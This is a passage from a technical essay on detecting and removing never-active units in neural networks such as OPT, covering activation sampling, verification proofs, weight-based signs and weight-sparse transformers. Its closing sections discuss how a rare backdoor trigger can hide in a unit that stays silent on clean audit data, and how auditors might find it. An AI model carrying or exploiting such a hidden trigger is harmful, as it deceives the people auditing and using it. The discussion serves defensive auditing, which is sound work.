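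These are upper limits, and most silent units probably fire far less often. But a unit that fires on one token in 10 million has a 14% chance of staying silent on the sample, even though it would fire 18,000 times in the corpus. The limit also applies to only one unit at a time. Covering all 36,864 units of a layer in the largest model at once raises the 3 to about 13.5 and the limit to about 120,000 activations. Lowering the single-unit limit to 100 activations would take 5.4 billion tokens, 270 times as many as the sample had.

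Tokens from the same document aren't independent. If a unit fires throughout certain documents and nowhere else, the sample size that matters is the number of documents. If documents in the sample and the corpus have similar lengths, then by the same calculation, up to 27,000 documents in the corpus could activate the unit, rather than 27,000 tokens.

The limit also holds only for the kind of text the analyst samples. OPT's training data included patents, film subtitles and books from Project Gutenberg, and Voita and colleagues name none of these among their probe data. Their data did include court opinions and medical abstracts, which are not among the collections that *Dolma* lists for OPT. An analyst deciding whether a unit's weights are leftovers should use probe data that match the training mixture as closely as possible, because only training inputs supplied gradients. Token position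 matters too, because Voita and colleagues found units that fire only at the first few positions of a text. An analyst who skips those positions would count these live units as silent.

Serra and colleagues measured the error from counting in small image classifiers. They ran each network on its training images and listed the units that were always off or always on, which made up 32% of the units for MNIST and about 41% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Only 0.6–1.2% of the listed units changed state on the test images. This is encouraging, but the test images came from the same source as the training images, and a test set is too small to reveal very rare activations.

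Developers could avoid the sampling problem by recording the last training step at which each unit fired. Training computes every activation anyway, so this would take one number per unit. The record would show exactly which units are never active and when each one stopped firing. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues already check for dead units during training with almost no overhead.

### Proving that no input activates a unit

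A proof covers every permitted input, including those that no sample contains. The simplest method uses interval bounds. If every input to a unit lies between a lower and an upper limit, the pre-activation can't exceed

b + (sum of positive weights × upper limits) + (sum of negative weights × lower limits)

If a unit's largest possible pre-activation is zero or less, the unit never fires. For the third unit of the small example layer, with weights (0, 2), bias −5 and inputs between 0 and 1, this maximum is 2 − 5 = −3. The limits on the layer's outputs then become the input limits for the next layer, and so on through the network.

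The limits get looser with depth because interval arithmetic treats the inputs to each layer as if they varied independently. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One linear layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them. The sum is 2x₁, which never exceeds 2, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. A unit that computes y₁ + y₂ − 3 can therefore never fire, but its interval upper bound is +1, which is too loose to prove this. In the paper's tests on MNIST classifiers, using interval bounds at some intermediate layers shifted the final bounds by about 2.5 to 6 in networks with four layers, and by 750 or more in one with six.

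Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the original input, but they need far more memory. When their bounds are too loose to settle a question, the result is "unknown". Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

Serra and colleagues use integer programming, an exact method. For each unit they introduce a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and write

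w · x + b = h − g, with 0 ≤ h ≤ Mz and 0 ≤ g ≤ M(1 − z)

where M is a number at least as large as h and g can get. If z is 1, g must be zero and h equals the pre-activation. If z is 0, h must be zero. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and a solver can search all valid inputs for the largest possible pre-activation. If that maximum is zero or less, no valid input activates the unit.

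In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam solved such a problem for each unit, which took about seven minutes for two layers of 100 units on a laptop processor. Their 2021 method solves one problem for the whole network. It looks for an input that activates as many of the remaining units as possible, crosses those units off, and repeats until the solver proves that no input can activate any of the rest. On CIFAR-10 networks it was typically 183 times faster, and it could handle two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100. One feedforward layer in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 23 times as many units as the largest of these networks.

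Whether any units could be proved inactive also depended on how the network was trained. In the 2020 experiments, networks trained without regularization had no provably inactive units. With a mild L1 penalty, the network with two layers of 100 units had about 19 in the first layer and 11 in the second, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

A unit may never have been active in training even if the proof of its inactivity fails, because valid inputs include many that never occur. Suppose a unit reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with a weight of 0.01 each and has a bias of −5. An all-white image would give a pre-activation of 2.84, so the unit isn't provably inactive. But Serra and colleagues report that the pixels of real digits add up to at most 320, which gives at most −1.8, so the unit never fires on a digit. They tried restricting valid inputs to images within the observed range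 of pixel sums, which would allow a proof for this unit. The restriction also made the solver about 18% faster on average. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) similarly defines a stable unit relative to a stated set of inputs.

For transformers, proofs about internal behaviour so far cover only small neighbourhoods of individual inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved which token an attention head in GPT-2 small attends to most when the input changes by only a few percent of the distance to the nearest other token. In the next larger GPT-2 model, certifying a single example took about 45 minutes. No comparable proof exists for a feedforward unit over all possible texts.

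Layer normalization gives a simple bound that holds at any depth. Before the learned scale and offset, its output has length at most √d, where d is the width. If w and b include the scale and offset, a unit's pre-activation therefore can't exceed |w|√d + b, and the unit is never active if this bound is negative. But the bound proves very little in practice. The silent rows in the largest OPT model that Voita and colleagues studied would have a length of about 0.3 if they were decayed initial values, so a proof would need a bias below about −29. An input in a random direction changes the pre-activation by only about 0.3, so a bias of −3 would silence such a unit on nearly all inputs.

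### Signs in the weights themselves

The weights alone can suggest that a unit is silent, but each sign fails for some kinds of unit. The most obvious sign, a small norm, works well when Adam with an L2 penalty has collapsed the silent units' rows. It fails when training used no decay, when rounding blocked the decay, or when the unit went silent late in training. It can also make live units with small but important weights look silent.

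Serra and colleagues compared their proofs with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first. Some connections of provably inactive units had such large weights that magnitude pruning would have kept them until it had deleted about 99% of the network. When both methods deleted the same number of connections, magnitude pruning kept 18% of the connections the proofs showed to be useless.

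Another sign of a never-active unit is that its row's entries look like independent random draws. This test can flag live units, since weights that barely moved in training also look random, and a learned direction spread evenly over hundreds of inputs can too. It can also miss units that were silent from the start, because their weights tend to point away from the data. For example, if the mean of a row's 768 entries is 0.1 standard deviations below zero, it is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and a routine test would reject the hypothesis that the row is random noise centred on zero.

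Chance-level alignment with units in other layers is a similar sign. At a width of 768, an untrained row's best cosine with 3,072 units in another layer is about 0.13, so an analyst might treat rows that never exceed this as untrained. This test can miss a unit that learned something before it went silent, because the unit keeps its alignments. It may also wrongly flag a live unit that reads mainly from token embeddings or attention and aligns with no earlier unit.

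The most specific sign that a unit was never active is that its row after training matches a rescaled copy of its initial row. Checking this requires the network's weights from before training, which others may be able to regenerate if the developers publish their code and random seed.

| What happened to the unit | Small norm | Random-looking entries | Chance-level alignment | Rescaled initial row |
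|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent throughout, no decay | Missed | Usually found | Usually found | Found |
| Silent throughout, strong decay | Found | Usually found | Usually found | Found |
| Learned, then went silent, no decay | Missed | Sometimes found | Usually missed | Missed |
| Live, but barely moved from its initial weights | Correctly passed | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Correctly passed |
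| Live, with small but useful weights | Wrongly flagged | Usually passed | Usually passed | Correctly passed |

These signs are most useful after an activation count. They can show whether a silent unit's weights are random leftovers or were learned, but they can't establish that the unit is silent.

### Deleting the units and checking the result

The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on probe data that matches the training mixture, and record each unit's largest pre-activation as well as its number of activations. A silent unit whose largest pre-activation was −0.01 is a much weaker candidate for deletion than one that never got above −3. For a small network, use a proof instead.
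2. For each silent unit, delete its row of the input matrix, its bias and its column of the output matrix. A gated unit has two input rows to delete.
3. Run the original and the reduced network on new data and compare their outputs.
4. Repeat the weight analysis on the reduced matrices.
5. Report both versions of the result, with the size and sources of the probe data and a list of the deleted units.

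The analyst can delete never-active units from all layers at once, because they send nothing to later layers. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam prove that the smaller network computes the same function on the chosen set of inputs, and *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) has a similar lemma. Neither method retrains the network.

If a unit's input weights have all collapsed to zero but its bias is positive, it outputs the same positive value on every input, so deleting it would change the network. The 2020 algorithm adds the unit's constant contribution to the biases of the next layer before deleting it. In a transformer, the analyst can add this contribution to the bias of the feedforward layer's output.

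When computing spectra, deleting the rows of never-active units is better than setting them to zero. Zero rows leave the nonzero singular values unchanged, but they still lower the noise estimate and therefore the Marchenko–Pastur edge, as in the earlier example where half the rows were almost zero.

The comparison in step 3 needs new data because every deleted unit was inactive on the original probe data, so matching outputs there would show only that the code works. Setting the units' weights to zero first, without changing the matrix shapes, helps because the outputs should then match exactly, whereas deletion can change the order of additions and thus the last digits of the outputs. Mehta and colleagues found that accuracy was unchanged when they zeroed silent filters, but this is weaker evidence than unchanged outputs, because small output changes often leave a network's classifications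 the same.

Reporting results with and without the silent units shows how much a finding depends on them. In the earlier example with 2,048 units, the top input direction differed by 42 degrees between the two versions. If the versions agree, readers needn't worry about how well the analyst chose which units to remove. Repeating a parameter decomposition takes a lot of compute, so it may make sense to delete the units first and run the original version on only one layer.

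### What changes in weight-sparse models

Training can also remove most of the leftover weights. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each AdamW step, the training code keeps only the largest entries of each matrix and sets the others to zero. A silent unit's weights get no gradient and shrink under decay, so they tend to be smaller than those of live units and get set to zero. The silent unit would then appear as an empty row.

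Gao and colleagues' code keeps at least four nonzero values for each neuron to reduce the number of dead neurons, so a neuron that dies anyway still has a few weights that do nothing. They report that many neurons still die, and they doubt whether they would use the rule again, because it raised the loss and may keep irrelevant neurons alive. Dead neurons could be hard to identify by counting their weights, since one working neuron in the paper's model, which responds to digits, has only nine nonzero input weights.

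Their models use GELU but keep only the largest quarter of activations at each point and set the others to zero, so a unit is never active if it never ranks in that quarter. Deleting such a unit doesn't change which other activations are kept, as long as the analyst keeps the same number as before, not a quarter of the smaller layer.

Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually read such circuits without task-specific data. The components of a circuit that closes quoted strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, and the team is optimistic about tracing it from the weights alone. A circuit that counts nested brackets has 283 connections, plus 1,217 in parts that the team left out of its description, and they expect tracing it without data to be difficult. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability,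 so the method won't replace existing models.

In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights to zero, measured which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. When tested on new text, the rules held up for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

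This method handles silent units automatically, because removing one of their weights has no effect on the text. But their nonzero weights would still count as unexplained, which lowers the reported share of weights explained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat weights that are exactly zero as trivially explained and leave them out of the percentages. It would make sense to treat the weights of silent units the same way.

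### The objection that this brings data back

Filtering by activations seems to give up the main advantage of reading weights directly, because the list of silent units depends on the chosen inputs.

The filter needs much less from the data than a full activation analysis does. Analyzing what a unit represents requires a representative set of inputs that activate it, while the filter only has to determine whether each unit ever activates. As Serra and colleagues point out, a single valid input that activates a unit proves it live, while proving it inactive requires ruling out every input. Extra data can therefore only remove units from the deletion list, and the data doesn't have to be natural. Random tokens, computer-generated text or inputs optimized to activate a particular unit would all work. The filter also doesn't show what the live units do, so that part of the explanation still comes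 from the weights.

This reply seems sufficient for descriptive work, such as counting the directions a layer has learned. Some knowledge of the inputs is needed anyway, because a unit's weights and bias don't determine whether it ever fires. Leaving the silent units in also makes an assumption about the inputs, that all units matter. In the OPT layers where most units are silent, this is a worse assumption than one based on 20 million tokens.

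The reply is much weaker for someone looking for backdoors. Suppose an attacker puts a secret trigger into one training token per million. If the model trains on 2 million tokens per step, a unit that detects the trigger fires about twice per step and learns as thoroughly as a detector for any rare word. It never fires on clean probe data, however large the sample. The 3/N limit doesn't apply, because the clean data isn't a sample of the text the model trained on. Searching for activating inputs may not help either, since Kabra and colleagues cite backdoors that no efficient search can set off. Deleting the silent units would then remove the trigger detector that the audit was meant to find.

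An auditor should therefore separate the silent units from the live ones and analyse both groups. This keeps the leftover weights out of the live network's spectra and connection tables without discarding them. Among the silent units, a trigger detector should look different from a unit that never learned. Rows of decayed initial weights should have nearly equal lengths, as estimated earlier for OPT, so a trained row would probably stand out. The auditor could also look for silent rows that align with other units or with tokens far more strongly than chance would explain. Some of the rows that stand out will belong to units that learned something harmless and then went silent, and the weights alone may not distinguish these from a backdoor.

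The evidence is better when the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, as in the method of Zhong and Raghunathan. If a unit stayed silent throughout fine-tuning, its row either didn't change or had all its weights shrink by the same factor. A row that changed direction must have received gradients, so some input in the fine-tuning data activated its unit, even if the unit is silent on all the auditor's text in both versions. That input could be an ordinary one that the auditor's text lacked, but the auditor would have a short list of such units to investigate.
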